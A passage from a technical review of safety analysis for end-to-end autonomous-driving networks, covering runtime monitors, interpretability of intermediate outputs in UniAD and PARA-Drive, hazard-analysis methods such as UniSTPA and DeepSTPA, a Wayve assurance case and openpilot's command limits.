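Bends are a more serious problem. After three seconds, VAD's path was more than a metre to one side of the human driver's in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight roads and 52.5% on strongly curved ones. On the strongly curved roads, the best monitor ranked failures correctly only about 70% of the time. The monitor was weakest where the network failed most often, which undermines any calculation that assumes the two fail independently. The monitors were also only about 70% accurate at predicting plans that passed within a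 metre of another road user. Advani and colleagues used recorded drives, in which VAD never controlled a car, so a plan that differed from the human's may still have been safe.

A monitor doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of testing either. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of the network's failures, engineers need to test it on 299 failures, and it must catch them all. If the network fails once in 100 cases, collecting those failures takes about 29,900 cases. Engineers would need about as many cases to test the network and monitor together and show that the network fails and the monitor misses it less than once in 10,000 cases. They save effort only if they can provoke failures deliberately, for example by injecting errors, and if those failures resemble the ones that occur on the road.

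The checks also add computation, which Pitale and colleagues acknowledge may delay the car's response. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 3 metres further for every tenth of a second of delay.

### A similar design on the road

No published study appears to have applied HySAFE-AI to a deployed network or compared its scores with measured failures. Nvidia's products include designs similar to the mitigated one, although Nvidia doesn't present them as applications of the method. Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end driving system in parallel with a classical safety stack. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of Nvidia's full driving stack. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,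 said that when confidence is low, the evaluator "decides we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed, 2026).

The classical stack gives the car something to follow when every plan from the network fails a check, which a design that only rejects plans cannot do. It may also fail more independently than a monitor that reads the network's own features, since its software works differently. But if both stacks depend on a camera that faces low sun, they can lose the same line at the same moment, so Kani stresses the car's mix of sensors and its redundant hardware. The switch to the classical stack also depends on the evaluator detecting that something is wrong, which it may not do if the network is following the tar with high confidence.

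Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. Euro NCAP's rating covers crash protection and assistance functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, so it is evidence about the car as a whole. It does not measure how many of the end-to-end system's dangerous plans the evaluator rejects in time, which is the number required for the AND gate.

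## Networks with readable intermediate outputs

Nobody has specified what the blocks between the encoder and the planner in HySAFE-AI's reference design should output. Modular end-to-end networks have readable outputs at some of these points because their developers train decoders to reproduce human labels, such as boxes around vehicles. An engineer can then look up "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" in the log, much as in a conventional stack. But the entry helps explain an accident only if the detection influenced the car's path.

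### How UniAD gets from six cameras to a path

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, the network that Czarnecki and Kuwajima excluded from their method. Many later designs were based on it. UniAD first converts the images from six cameras into an overhead grid of 200 by 200 cells that reaches about 51 metres from the car in each direction. Each cell holds a latent representation of 256 numbers.

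The tracking part reads this grid to find road users and follow them from frame to frame. It represents each one by a query, another list of 256 numbers, which a decoder can turn into a box. The mapping part does the same for lanes and crossings. The motion-forecasting part combines both sets of queries and predicts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. An occupancy part predicts which cells road users will fill over the next two seconds. The planner starts from a query for the car itself and a command such as "turn left", reads the grid again and outputs six waypoints covering three seconds. A final step shifts this path away from cells that the occupancy part predicts will be full.

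The network's parts mostly exchange hidden queries rather than boxes. Hu and colleagues argue that this reduces the effect of errors, because a query may still contain information that is missing from an incorrect box. The occupancy map is the only readable description of traffic that directly affects the planned path.

The developers trained tracking and mapping first, for six passes through the data, and then all the parts for another 20 passes on the sum of their errors:

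L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan

In the second stage they froze the layers that produce the grid, so planning errors could change how the later parts used the grid but not the grid itself. Later networks arrange their modules in sequence, in parallel or in a mixture of the two, as *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes.

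### When a readable output can explain an accident

Suppose such a car hits a pedestrian whom its tracker never reported. The obvious explanation is that the tracker missed the pedestrian, so the planner didn't brake. Let r be the readable report, h the hidden features that also reach the planner, and g the planner, so that the path is g(r, h). The explanation can fail in four ways, and each gives a condition for using the report as an event in a causal trace:

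1. The report is accurate. If the tracker misses half of all pedestrians on uneventful drives too, a miss explains little.
2. Changing the report changes the driving command as expected. If an engineer adds the pedestrian to r and leaves h alone, the car should brake.
3. No hidden path carries the same information around the report. If h also contains the pedestrian, the planner may have had all it needed to brake.
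4. The report's meaning survives retraining. Otherwise engineers have to check the other conditions again for every new version.

A hidden path is easiest to notice when the network reports no pedestrian but the car brakes anyway. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 approaches to a pedestrian, the tracker fails to report the pedestrian in 20. The car still brakes in 15 of those 20, because its planner also uses hidden features, and doesn't brake in the other 5. It also fails to brake in 5 of the 980 approaches in which the report was correct. An analyst who assumed that the planner relied only on the report would expect at least 20 failures to brake, but there are only 10.

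An event sequence diagram can still include a branch for the tracker's report. With the measured probabilities of 5 in 20 and 5 in 980, it gives the right total. But it can mislead engineers into thinking that a perfect tracker would cut the failures to about 5. If the planner ignores the report, and dark clothing hid the pedestrian from both the tracker and the planner, correcting the report would prevent none of the failures.

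### What UniAD's planner reads

UniAD's intermediate outputs are not very accurate. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, its tracker had a recall of 46.7%, so it missed more than half of the labelled road users. The overlap between its predicted lanes and the true lanes was 31.3% of their combined area. Both results beat those of earlier comparable networks, but an engineer investigating a crash would nearly always find something missing from these outputs.

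Hu and colleagues also give a real example similar to the unreported pedestrian. At an intersection, the tracker at first misses a fast car approaching from a distance, and it misses a stationary car in both frames shown. The planner's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each cell of the grid, are nevertheless high at both cars. Hu and colleagues present this as robustness, which it may well be for the passengers. For an analyst, it means that the planner can probably respond to objects the tracker misses. The weights don't prove this, because a planner can draw on a cell without changing its planned path.

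*MoDitector* (2025) judges a planner by the objects that earlier modules reported, even if other objects were really there. If the path avoids every reported object but hits an unreported one, the collision counts as a fault of the earlier modules. This test is useful for conventional stacks, but in UniAD it could miss a planner fault, because the planner may have had the unreported object in its hidden features and planned badly anyway.

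The occupancy map is a better candidate for an event because the step that uses it is an ordinary formula that penalises paths for straying from the planner's draft or coming close to occupied cells. An engineer can mark a cell as occupied, run the step again and see how the path moves. In one comparison by Hu and colleagues, adding this step reduced the collision rate at a three-second horizon from 1.39% to 1.05%.

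### Cutting the connections

In the Nvidia study *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) rebuilt UniAD with different connections between its parts and measured collisions more strictly, including pedestrians and using a finer grid. By this measure, removing the occupancy step lowered the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues had found. Weng and colleagues observed that the step often produces zigzag paths near several objects, so an output can clearly affect the path and still make it worse.

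They then removed the planner's access to the grid and gave the planner the output of one other part at a time, either in readable form or as hidden queries.

| Part that informs the planner | Collision rate with readable output | Collision rate with hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| Motion forecasting | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| Mapping | 1.22% | 0.20% |
| Occupancy | 1.85% | 0.38% |

A planner that received only the driving command had a collision rate of 5.88%. Giving the planner any of the outputs lowered that rate, but planners given readable outputs had about five to seven times as many collisions as those given hidden queries.

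In the table's mapping row, hidden queries reduced the collision rate to 0.20%, even though a lane map contains no vehicles. These queries must carry information besides lanes, most likely the car's own speed, which these planners did not otherwise receive. A network that has no cameras and uses only the car's own motion also had a collision rate of 0.20%. An analyst therefore can't infer everything a part's hidden queries contain from the part's name. The performance lost by using readable interfaces is probably also smaller than the table suggests, since engineers could give the planner a speedometer reading along with the boxes and the map.

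In the final PARA-Drive design, all the parts read the grid in parallel and pass nothing to each other. Its collision rate was 0.17%. After training, engineers can switch off every readable part without changing the planned path, and the network then runs nearly three times as fast as UniAD. Weng and colleagues say the design doesn't compromise interpretability. Engineers can still inspect the boxes, but deleting one cannot change the path, so no box can be an event in a trace of that path.

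The readable parts do matter during training. When Weng and colleagues trained a version without the occupancy part, the collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64%, even though the planner in the full version doesn't use that part's output. Removing the mapping part didn't increase collisions, but it raised the share of waypoints in the wrong lane from 1.20% to 3.03%. Training on the labels evidently improves the grid that the planner uses. Incorrect lane labels could therefore contribute to the drift in the bend even if the mapping part is switched off while the car is driving.

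These figures come from recorded drives in which the network never controlled the car. The network without cameras matched PARA-Drive's average distance from the human driver's path, about 0.56 metres, so a small distance is poor evidence of good perception. The difference between the two was clearer in turns and lane changes, where the network without cameras had a collision rate of 0.94%, against 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

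### Joint training and the spread of errors

A readable output keeps roughly the same meaning after retraining because training compares it with labels. A box, for example, still stands for a vehicle. The pattern of errors is less stable. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the tracker's main accuracy score stayed between 0.348 and 0.366 whichever other parts they trained with it, but the number of times it confused one road user with another ranged from 641 to 1,057. An analysis that depends on how long the tracker keeps following the same vehicle would have to be repeated for each version.

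Researchers disagree about how much joint training harms perception. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) treats perception and planning as competing for the representation they share in HiP-AD, another end-to-end network. Training separate parameters for the two tasks and then merging them improved the network's driving. Weng and colleagues found little sign of such a conflict. With the same image encoder, PARA-Drive tracked objects about as well as UniAD and mapped slightly better.

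Shared features also make it hard to assign an error to one part. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) added heavy noise to the input and then adapted perception and planning together. Across six networks, the adaptation undid on average 36.4% of the increase in path error and 30.0% of the increase in collisions. For UniAD, the figures were 29.5% and 34.8%. Because noisy images affect every part that depends on them, these figures don't show where the errors arose. To find out, an engineer would have to corrupt one intermediate result and leave the others intact.

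### Editing what a network predicts

Nvidia's 2017 image-shifting experiment altered only the camera image, whereas Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered values inside driving models in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. Their models receive vehicle positions and map data instead of images, so the results may not carry over to a network that must first detect vehicles from camera input.

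They trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of a model's internal numbers, to predict which of 64 squares another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The weights for a square also supply a way to edit the prediction. If v is the list of numbers that represents the other vehicle and w is the list of weights, averaged over the time steps, then

v′ = v + α · w

pushes the model's internal prediction towards that square, with a strength set by α. The researchers either moved a vehicle into the car's planned path or replaced a wrong prediction with the right one. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained to imitate human driving, in 37 of 58 for a model trained by trial and error in simulation, and in 40 of 64 for SMART, a published forecasting model. Correcting a wrong prediction often brought the plan back to a safer path.

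A causal trace needs this kind of evidence, but these experiments are still far from an accident investigation. About four in ten edits left the plan unchanged. That may not matter for a single accident, where the engineer needs only the edit for that accident to work, but a fault tree needs a link that holds in general. Jeon and colleagues also read the plan with another probe, so we can't tell from the count whether the steering or braking would have changed. Their squares are 12.5 metres wide, far too coarse to show that a car is 60 centimetres out of position in its lane.

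The probes did suggest a cause for some collisions. The signal for the vehicle the car was about to hit became strong only in the last second before impact. The car in the braking example needs almost two seconds of full braking to stop from 54 km/h, so "registered the vehicle too late" would be a useful event in a trace. But a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so the models may have registered the vehicle earlier.

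Another test showed why an output must have the expected effect. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, the models left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. The models had apparently come to depend on traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it.

### Written reasons

Some newer networks write down a reason before they output a path, for example that the car will slow for a pedestrian. These vision-language-action models appear to supply the causal trace themselves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path follows from the reason in four of them, including two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo. They kept the scene the same and rewrote the model's reason, for instance to recommend passing a stopped truck on the other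 side. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of meaning = shift after the altered reason − shift after the paraphrase

The effect was small compared with the shift from blanking the cameras, though a shift that is small by that comparison could still take a car over a lane line. They also erased from the images the object that a model had named as its reason, then let the model write a new reason and plan a new path. They conclude from both experiments that the written reasons are only weakly coupled to the driving.

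In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers gave models contradictory reasons in the same scene, for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths as long as they also had camera images or the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. On this evidence, an investigator shouldn't treat a logged sentence about a pedestrian as the reason the car braked, even if it describes the scene correctly.

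### Readable objects on the road

Designers defend readable outputs mainly for their practical uses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system behind the company's driverless cars. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The parts are connected by hidden features and trained together, but the system also produces readable objects and road layouts. Waymo says that these let it check the driving while the car is on the road, run realistic large-scale simulations and grade the results. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with at least 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers. That record doesn't show how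 much the car's path depends on the readable objects.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, doubt that engineers can keep securing such systems part by part. As prediction and planning increasingly influence each other, their circular reasoning may lead to bad driving even when every value passed between them is within its permitted range. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* views internal structure more favourably, but holds that it must be judged by whether it supports safe planning.

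The two sides are partly talking about different uses. To inspect a scene or build a simulation from it, an engineer needs accurate objects, whether or not the planner used them. To trace an accident, the engineer also has to know that those objects affected the path. A PARA-Drive display would be good enough for inspection or simulation but wouldn't help trace an accident.

A separate check can make the reported objects affect what the car does even if the planner ignores them. Waymo's cars have a validation layer that verifies each path the network generates. If such a layer compares the path with the reported objects, it can reject a path that conflicts with a reported pedestrian, and an engineer can trace the rejection through the layer's rules. In the invented example, this check would catch the 5 failures in which the tracker had reported the pedestrian and miss the other 5. If the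 tracker and the planner failed independently, they would fail together only about 0.2 times in 1,000 approaches. Waymo's account gives no figure for how often its object reports and planned paths are wrong at the same time.

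## Tracing hazards to data and training: UniSTPA and a Wayve assurance case

Developers may not know what a planner responds to, but they know how they made it. They chose which roads to record, told people how to label the images, wrote the formula that scores errors and decided which tests the network had to pass. Each of these steps has a purpose and usually a written record, so an analyst can treat the steps as components even if the network has none. UniSTPA does this by extending STPA, the analysis of unsafe control actions, to cover the network's development as well as its operation on the road. Researchers at the University of Warwick and the London company Wayve have divided the safety argument for Wayve's driving network in a similar way.

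### Five stages around one black box

Ordinary STPA treats an end-to-end network as a single black-box controller. Kou and colleagues object that it also covers only the period after deployment. It therefore leaves out problems that arise earlier, such as a gap in the training data. UniSTPA applies the same steps to a larger diagram, which includes five life-cycle stages and shows separate modules inside the model for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning.

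In the first stage, information gathering, developers choose the roads, traffic and weather that training must cover. Data preparation turns sensor and map data into input for the model. In closed-loop training, the model drives in a simulated world that responds to its actions. Verification checks the paths the model plans, and deployment puts the model into a car. A developer's decision counts as a control action, so if developers leave out an important kind of scene, the analyst records the action as "not provided", just as if a controller had failed to brake.

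The example is a highway function that drives by itself but may ask the driver to take over. Kou and colleagues start from four losses: injury, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and a loss of users' trust. They name six hazards, each of which can lead to two to four of these losses. They then list 14 unsafe control actions, each of which can cause one to three of the hazards.

| Stage | Unsafe control actions listed | One example | Hazards it can cause |
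|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | Omitting tunnel entrances and exits with strong contrast | Wrong lane position; driving outside permitted conditions |
| Data preparation | 3 | Marking temporary speed limits incompletely on the map | Wrong response to traffic signals |
| Closed-loop training | 4 | Training perception that detects small debris poorly | Wrong lane position; too little distance from other road users |
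| Verification | 2 | Overlooking conflicts between paths in dense traffic | Too little distance from other road users; unreasonable path |
| Deployment | 3 | Failing to ask the driver to take over | Driving outside permitted conditions; failed handover |

Eight of the 14 actions can leave too little distance from other road users, while only one can cause a failed handover. These counts don't measure risk, because the researchers picked the entries to illustrate the method. For the car that drifts in the bend, the closest entry is the one about tunnels, which also concerns difficult light. That row would cover low sun on fresh tar only if an analyst thought to add it.

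### From debris on the road to a new dataset

The debris example, which Kou and colleagues label UCA-LT1, shows a complete chain from a control action to losses. The control action is the training of the perception module. It is unsafe if the trained module often fails to detect small obstacles on the highway, such as lost cargo. A late swerve around a fallen ladder, for instance, could take the car out of its lane or too close to another car. Wrong lane position can lead to all four losses, and too little distance can lead to all of them except traffic violations.

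Kou and colleagues list three possible causes. The training data may contain too few small obstacles, people may have labelled them badly, or the network's design may make it poor at extracting the features of small moving targets. The resulting requirements are to build a dedicated dataset with labelling standards for small obstacles, which addresses the first two causes, and to redesign the network to extract features at several scales, which addresses the third.

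This is useful because it turns a general worry about debris into answerable questions, such as how many labelled ladders the dataset contains. But the chain has a gap at the level of hazards. The distance hazard concerns only other road users, so if the car stays centred and drives straight into the ladder, neither hazard applies, even though the list of losses includes damage from hitting static obstacles.

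The requirements also lack numbers. At 110 km/h, full braking at 8 m/s² takes about 58 metres. A testable version might therefore require the car to respond to a 20-centimetre object at 75 metres in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches.

Engineers can sometimes confirm a design cause by arithmetic. UniAD's overhead grid, for example, reaches about 51 metres from the car. A highway car using the same grid couldn't represent the ladder until it was too close to stop, however many ladders its training data contained. Even if it braked the instant the ladder entered the grid, it would still hit the ladder at about 11 m/s.

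### Causes that nobody has tested

Testing whether too few debris images or poor labels contribute to the failure would require an experiment, and Kou and colleagues report none. Engineers could train one network on the original data, one with more images of debris, one with better labels and one with the new design, then count how often each fails to respond to debris. Testing every combination of the three changes would require eight versions. Each version would need to be trained several times, since networks trained on the same data from different random starting values may behave differently. If adding images made no difference, engineers could drop sample volume from the analysis.

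Such measurements would also help a team set priorities. Kou and colleagues trace six of their 14 unsafe control actions to 20 causes and 17 requirements. They give no basis for deciding which requirement to address first, and leave quantitative analysis to future work. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this difficulty as a general limitation of STPA, which produces many scenarios that are hard to rank.

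The claim that UniSTPA is better than other methods rests on a table in which Kou and colleagues rate five methods themselves. For learning-based systems, they rate fault trees and FMEA "weak", STPA "moderate" and UniSTPA "strong". They also give UniSTPA and STPA the same rating for cost and time, which is hard to believe because UniSTPA repeats much of the work for five stages. A fairer test would have separate teams analyse the same car, each with a different method, and compare the hazards they found.

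The study covers only modular end-to-end networks. This matters for its analysis of the modules, whose outputs may have little influence on the path, as PARA-Drive showed, but much less for its analysis of the life-cycle stages. Only three of the 14 unsafe control actions concern a named module. The other 11, such as leaving out tunnel scenes, could apply to a monolithic network almost unchanged. The debris entry would need rewording because a monolithic network has no perception module to train, but developers could still count the ladders in the training data.

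UCA-LT1 also doesn't specify a triggering condition, such as wet asphalt at dusk, where a ladder that is easy to detect on dry concrete may be almost invisible. *AV-SLAF* (Lyu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) does link performance limitations to triggering conditions, for driverless port vehicles. It obtains 84 such pairs by combining STPA with cause trees and models of the algorithms inside each module. Its partial cause tree covers the planning and control module. Modelling a module's internal logic is much easier if a programmer wrote it than if training produced it.

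### DeepSTPA: reward functions and pixel steps

DeepSTPA, introduced in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), had already extended STPA to the development process and to the layers inside a network. Kou and colleagues cite that paper, but it contradicts their claim that all current methods treat deep-learning models as monolithic black boxes. Qi and colleagues also surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. In 29 of them, the analysts modelled only the system in operation, and none of the 31 went below the level of a whole component.

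The researchers tried DeepSTPA on an automatic emergency brake that developers train by trial and error in simulation. The network estimates the future reward of each possible action, such as braking, and the brake carries out the action with the highest estimate. With ordinary STPA, an analyst finds that the brake may fail to give the correct signal. DeepSTPA also covers developers' errors, such as an incomplete reward function. If the developers penalise collisions but forget a secondary goal, the network may learn to ignore that goal, and the analyst can trace the fault to the reward function.

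The entries for the network's layers are less convincing. One lists as a cause a convolutional layer whose filter window is too large or moves across the image in steps that are too long. Long steps are a plausible cause. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20-centimetre object 60 metres away is about three pixels wide, and a three-pixel-wide window that advances eight pixels at a time could skip it. But a larger window would help here, because it would close the gaps. An engineer would have to retrain the network with different window sizes and step lengths to find out which matters.

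Another entry is the gap between the estimated reward and the real one. Engineers can measure this gap because each estimate belongs to a named action and the simulator can supply the actual reward. But the gap adds little to a trace, because the estimates come from the last layer, only one step before the action. The remedies are also general. Two of them, replaying past experiences and balancing exploration with known good actions, are normal parts of the training method that Qi and colleagues analysed.

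Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively", compared with "partially" for STPA. They made this comparison themselves, against an earlier STPA study of emergency braking, and acknowledge that the result is unsurprising because a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. The longer list may contain more real causes or only more candidates. They also rate DeepSTPA's time and difficulty "high", against "low" for STPA. *RL-STPA* (2026) also adapts the steps of STPA, in this case to networks trained by trial and error, on the grounds that those steps correspond clearly to parts only in conventionally engineered systems.

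### The argument for Wayve's network

Analysts using UniSTPA work backward from losses to their causes, while those building an assurance case, also called a safety case, look for evidence to support the claim that the vehicle is safe. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) presents parts of such a case for Wayve's driving system, AV2.0. Six of the seven authors work at Warwick and one at Wayve. The system is in use on public roads, and in September 2026 Wayve (2026) announced supervised rides with Uber in London.

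Chen and colleagues describe AV2.0 as a single neural network that performs all driving tasks, but the two papers they cite for this are about telecommunications. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, provides better support in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He accepts an interviewer's summary of sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic network in between, but only "at a very simple level". In July 2026, Shirouzu reported for Reuters that the system also produces a safety map of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths, so AV2.0 may have readable intermediate outputs. Whether it does would not change the assurance case, because none of the case's branches corresponds to a part of the network.

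The case follows a framework called Assurance 2.0, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence, together with "defeaters". A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, and the developers must either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. Chen and colleagues divide the top claim on three levels:

1. The first level follows the phases of development: requirements, testing (verification and validation), and monitoring after deployment.
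2. The second level divides these phases into 15 steps taken from international standards, such as test planning or incident handling.
3. The third level divides each step by factors that come from quality control in manufacturing: people, machines, methods, material and environment. A sixth factor, measurement, checks the other five.

Each of the five factors needs one argument and one measurement of its evidence, so a full case has at least

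15 steps × 5 factors × 2 = 150 subcases

Chen and colleagues keep the subcases in 15 worksheets. They publish three, which cover the material for the requirements phase, the people in the testing phase and the methods used after deployment.

The Wayve case has no separate branch for training, which creates the driving behaviour. Chen and colleagues fold component development into the requirements phase, whose five steps are collecting, analysing, specifying, checking and managing requirements. They treat the training data as material for requirement analysis, so an analyst could record missing images of debris there. But one of UniSTPA's entries is a model whose training emphasised efficient cruising too much and safe merging too little, and it is hard to see where an analyst would record that in the Wayve case.

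### From "acceptably safe" to a scoring report

The branch for training data begins with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues replace this with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. The side claim is very hard to establish, because it has to cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

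In the requirements phase, the branch for material contains the claim that the documents and data used in requirement analysis are appropriate. One piece of evidence for this is a prioritised set of requirements. A further measurement claim is that the set meets the criteria of several standards and of OASISS, a method for checking datasets. The branch ends with the evidence for the measurement claim, which is a requirements validation report and an OASISS scoring report. Chen and colleagues give neither the score nor the threshold below which a dataset would fail. The other published worksheets also list kinds of documents but no results.

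The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) explains how OASISS, which Warwick developed with Wayve, checks a dataset. The first step is to check completeness. If a car isn't meant to drive in snow but will operate in London, where it sometimes snows, the data should still include snow. The second is to check representativeness, which requires situations to appear about as often in the data as in the area where the car will drive. In the third step, developers may explain why the car is safe even though the data fails part of the check.

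A dataset could pass the first two steps and the car could still follow the tar. A representative dataset contains low sun on fresh tar in a bend as rarely as real roads do, so the scene has almost no effect on training. Completeness depends on which combinations of conditions the developers check. If they describe each scene by 20 conditions with five possible values each, they can easily check all 100 values, but low sun, fresh tar and a bend together are one of 142,500 combinations of three values from different conditions.

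The evidence in the worksheet on people is even more indirect. Chen and colleagues propose using testers' résumés, backed by reports on their qualifications and experience, to show that suitable people carry out the tests. This has some value because a competent test manager is more likely to notice a weak test, but the résumés would be the same whether the network fails once in 100 bends or once in a million. Test results would belong in the worksheet on material for the testing phase, which they don't publish.

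The published worksheets also have no column for defeaters, which were the framework's main protection against a one-sided argument. A useful defeater for the dataset branch would be "the network may follow bright tar in low sun". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence. Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick professor and co-author, told Shirouzu that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop than conventional ones, but would not call either technology safer.

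### Explaining one wrong turn

The development process can meet the conditions for a causal trace, which a monolithic network does not. The dataset, the labelling rules and the error formula are named, somebody can specify what each should be, and engineers can change one and retrain. If the records show that no recording contained fresh tar in low sun, an investigator has found a possible source of weakness. The investigator can find this gap before any accident, and developers can correct it.

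But every car that runs the same version of the network has the same gap in its training on every trip, so the gap alone can't explain why one car left the road on a Tuesday evening when thousands of others took the same bend safely. The investigator also needs to know the triggering condition and the events that led from the bright tar to the steering command.

Retraining can strengthen the evidence that the gap in the data contributed to the accident. Suppose engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and use it to test newly trained networks. They train ten on the original data, each from different random starting values, and seven follow the tar. They train ten more with added images of low sun on fresh tar, and only one follows it. This would be good evidence that the missing images made the accident more likely. The three networks that stayed in the lane without the extra images would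 show that the gap did not make the accident inevitable.

None of the 20 runs would show what happened inside the network in the car that crashed. It may have failed to detect the painted line, or detected both lines and followed the brighter one. These are different event sequences that need different corrections. More exposure control in the camera might help only in the first case. An event sequence diagram for the accident would still go straight from the low sun to the steering command, though the analyst could now add the missing images as a background cause that raises the probability of that step.

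UniSTPA tries to link problems on the road to stages of development through runtime monitors. If the monitor that checks planned paths detects a problem, the developers add scenes to the verification library. If the perception monitor detects one, they improve the model's training or design, and if there are problems with the car's own motion data, they recalibrate sensors. This is a sensible way to make sure somebody acts on a warning, but it assigns each symptom to a stage in advance. A bad path can also come from a labelling error, and adding a verification scene would then expose the error again without removing it.

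The Wayve case also has a branch for incidents. Its evidence is a set of documented incident-analysis techniques, assessed by auditing the documents. The techniques include STPA and CAST, a related method for analysing accidents after they happen. An investigator who uses them on AV2.0 still has to explain why the network, the single controller with which UniSTPA began, issued the command.

Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan in the year ending March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that the system is the "most advanced" but that it is difficult to look inside it and see how it makes decisions. Nissan's engineers could use records of the training data to find out which roads and weather the network has learned from, but not why the van made a particular turn.

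## Limiting what the network can do: openpilot

Engineers who can't explain a network's commands can still limit which commands reach the car. The American company comma.ai does this with openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese article about the company, openpilot runs on a $999 device that drivers mount on the windscreen and connect to their car's electronics. A small conventional program checks the neural network's commands before they reach the car and blocks any outside fixed limits. In a hazard analysis, the network is still a single event, but this program is a component with a specified job, and engineers can test it on its own.

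### From the camera to the steering motor

*openpilot 0.11* describes the current driving policy as a small transformer whose input is the last two seconds of driving, at five frames a second. Comma trained the policy inside a world model, a 2-billion-parameter network that generates driving video and suggested next actions. The world model was itself trained on 2.5 million minutes of recorded driving. During the policy's training, comma added errors in steering, braking and timing so that the policy would learn to recover from them.

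A vision network also predicts lane lines, road edges and the vehicle ahead. These predictions are only for display, except that a fallback uses the prediction of the vehicle ahead. As with the boxes in PARA-Drive, deleting a lane line from the display would not change the steering.

Commands reach the car through the panda, a microcontroller connected to the car's internal network. According to *opendbc*, the guide to comma's car-control code, the panda sends nothing when it powers up. It lets driving commands through once the driver turns on cruise control, and blocks them again as soon as the driver brakes or cancels. While it is letting commands through, it limits how large and sudden they can be.

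Comma's current safety document, *Safety*, gives two main requirements, which the company set after a hazard analysis and an FMEA. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Neither requirement says that the car must stay in its lane or stop for an obstacle.

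The FMEA of a monolithic network has only one row, "wrong steering command", but this is less of a handicap here because the panda responds to an excessive command the same way whether low sun or a corrupted memory cell caused it. Engineers can also test this response thoroughly. Comma runs tests for every supported car variant, and those tests must execute every line of the safety code. It also deliberately alters the code to check that the tests detect the changes. Since most checks compare a number with a threshold, the tests can concentrate on values just above and below it.

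These tests remain valid when comma retrains the network, unlike most analyses of a network's internals. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma says that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network that drives. It invites users to experiment with other driving models, provided they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. But the article's first principle is that the driver must always pay attention, and openpilot checks this with another neural network, which watches the driver through a camera. If it detects distraction, openpilot sounds an alert. The safety argument therefore depends partly on the driver-monitoring network.

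### About a second to react

Comma bases its limits on ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping systems, and ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. For a worked example, we assume limits of 3 m/s² on lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ on lateral jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* lists a similar jerk value, 0.5 g per second (about 4.9 m/s³), from a UN steering regulation.

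A car 1.8 metres wide is centred in a straight lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. The network suddenly steers as hard to the right as the limits allow.

1. The sideways acceleration takes 3 / 5 = 0.6 seconds to reach its limit. By then the car is moving sideways at ½ × 5 × 0.6² = 0.9 m/s and has moved 5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 metres.
2. It has 0.72 metres left, which it covers at a constant 3 m/s². Solving 0.72 = 0.9t + 1.5t² gives t ≈ 0.45 seconds.
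3. The car therefore reaches the line after about 1.05 seconds. At 110 km/h, it travels 32 metres in that time.

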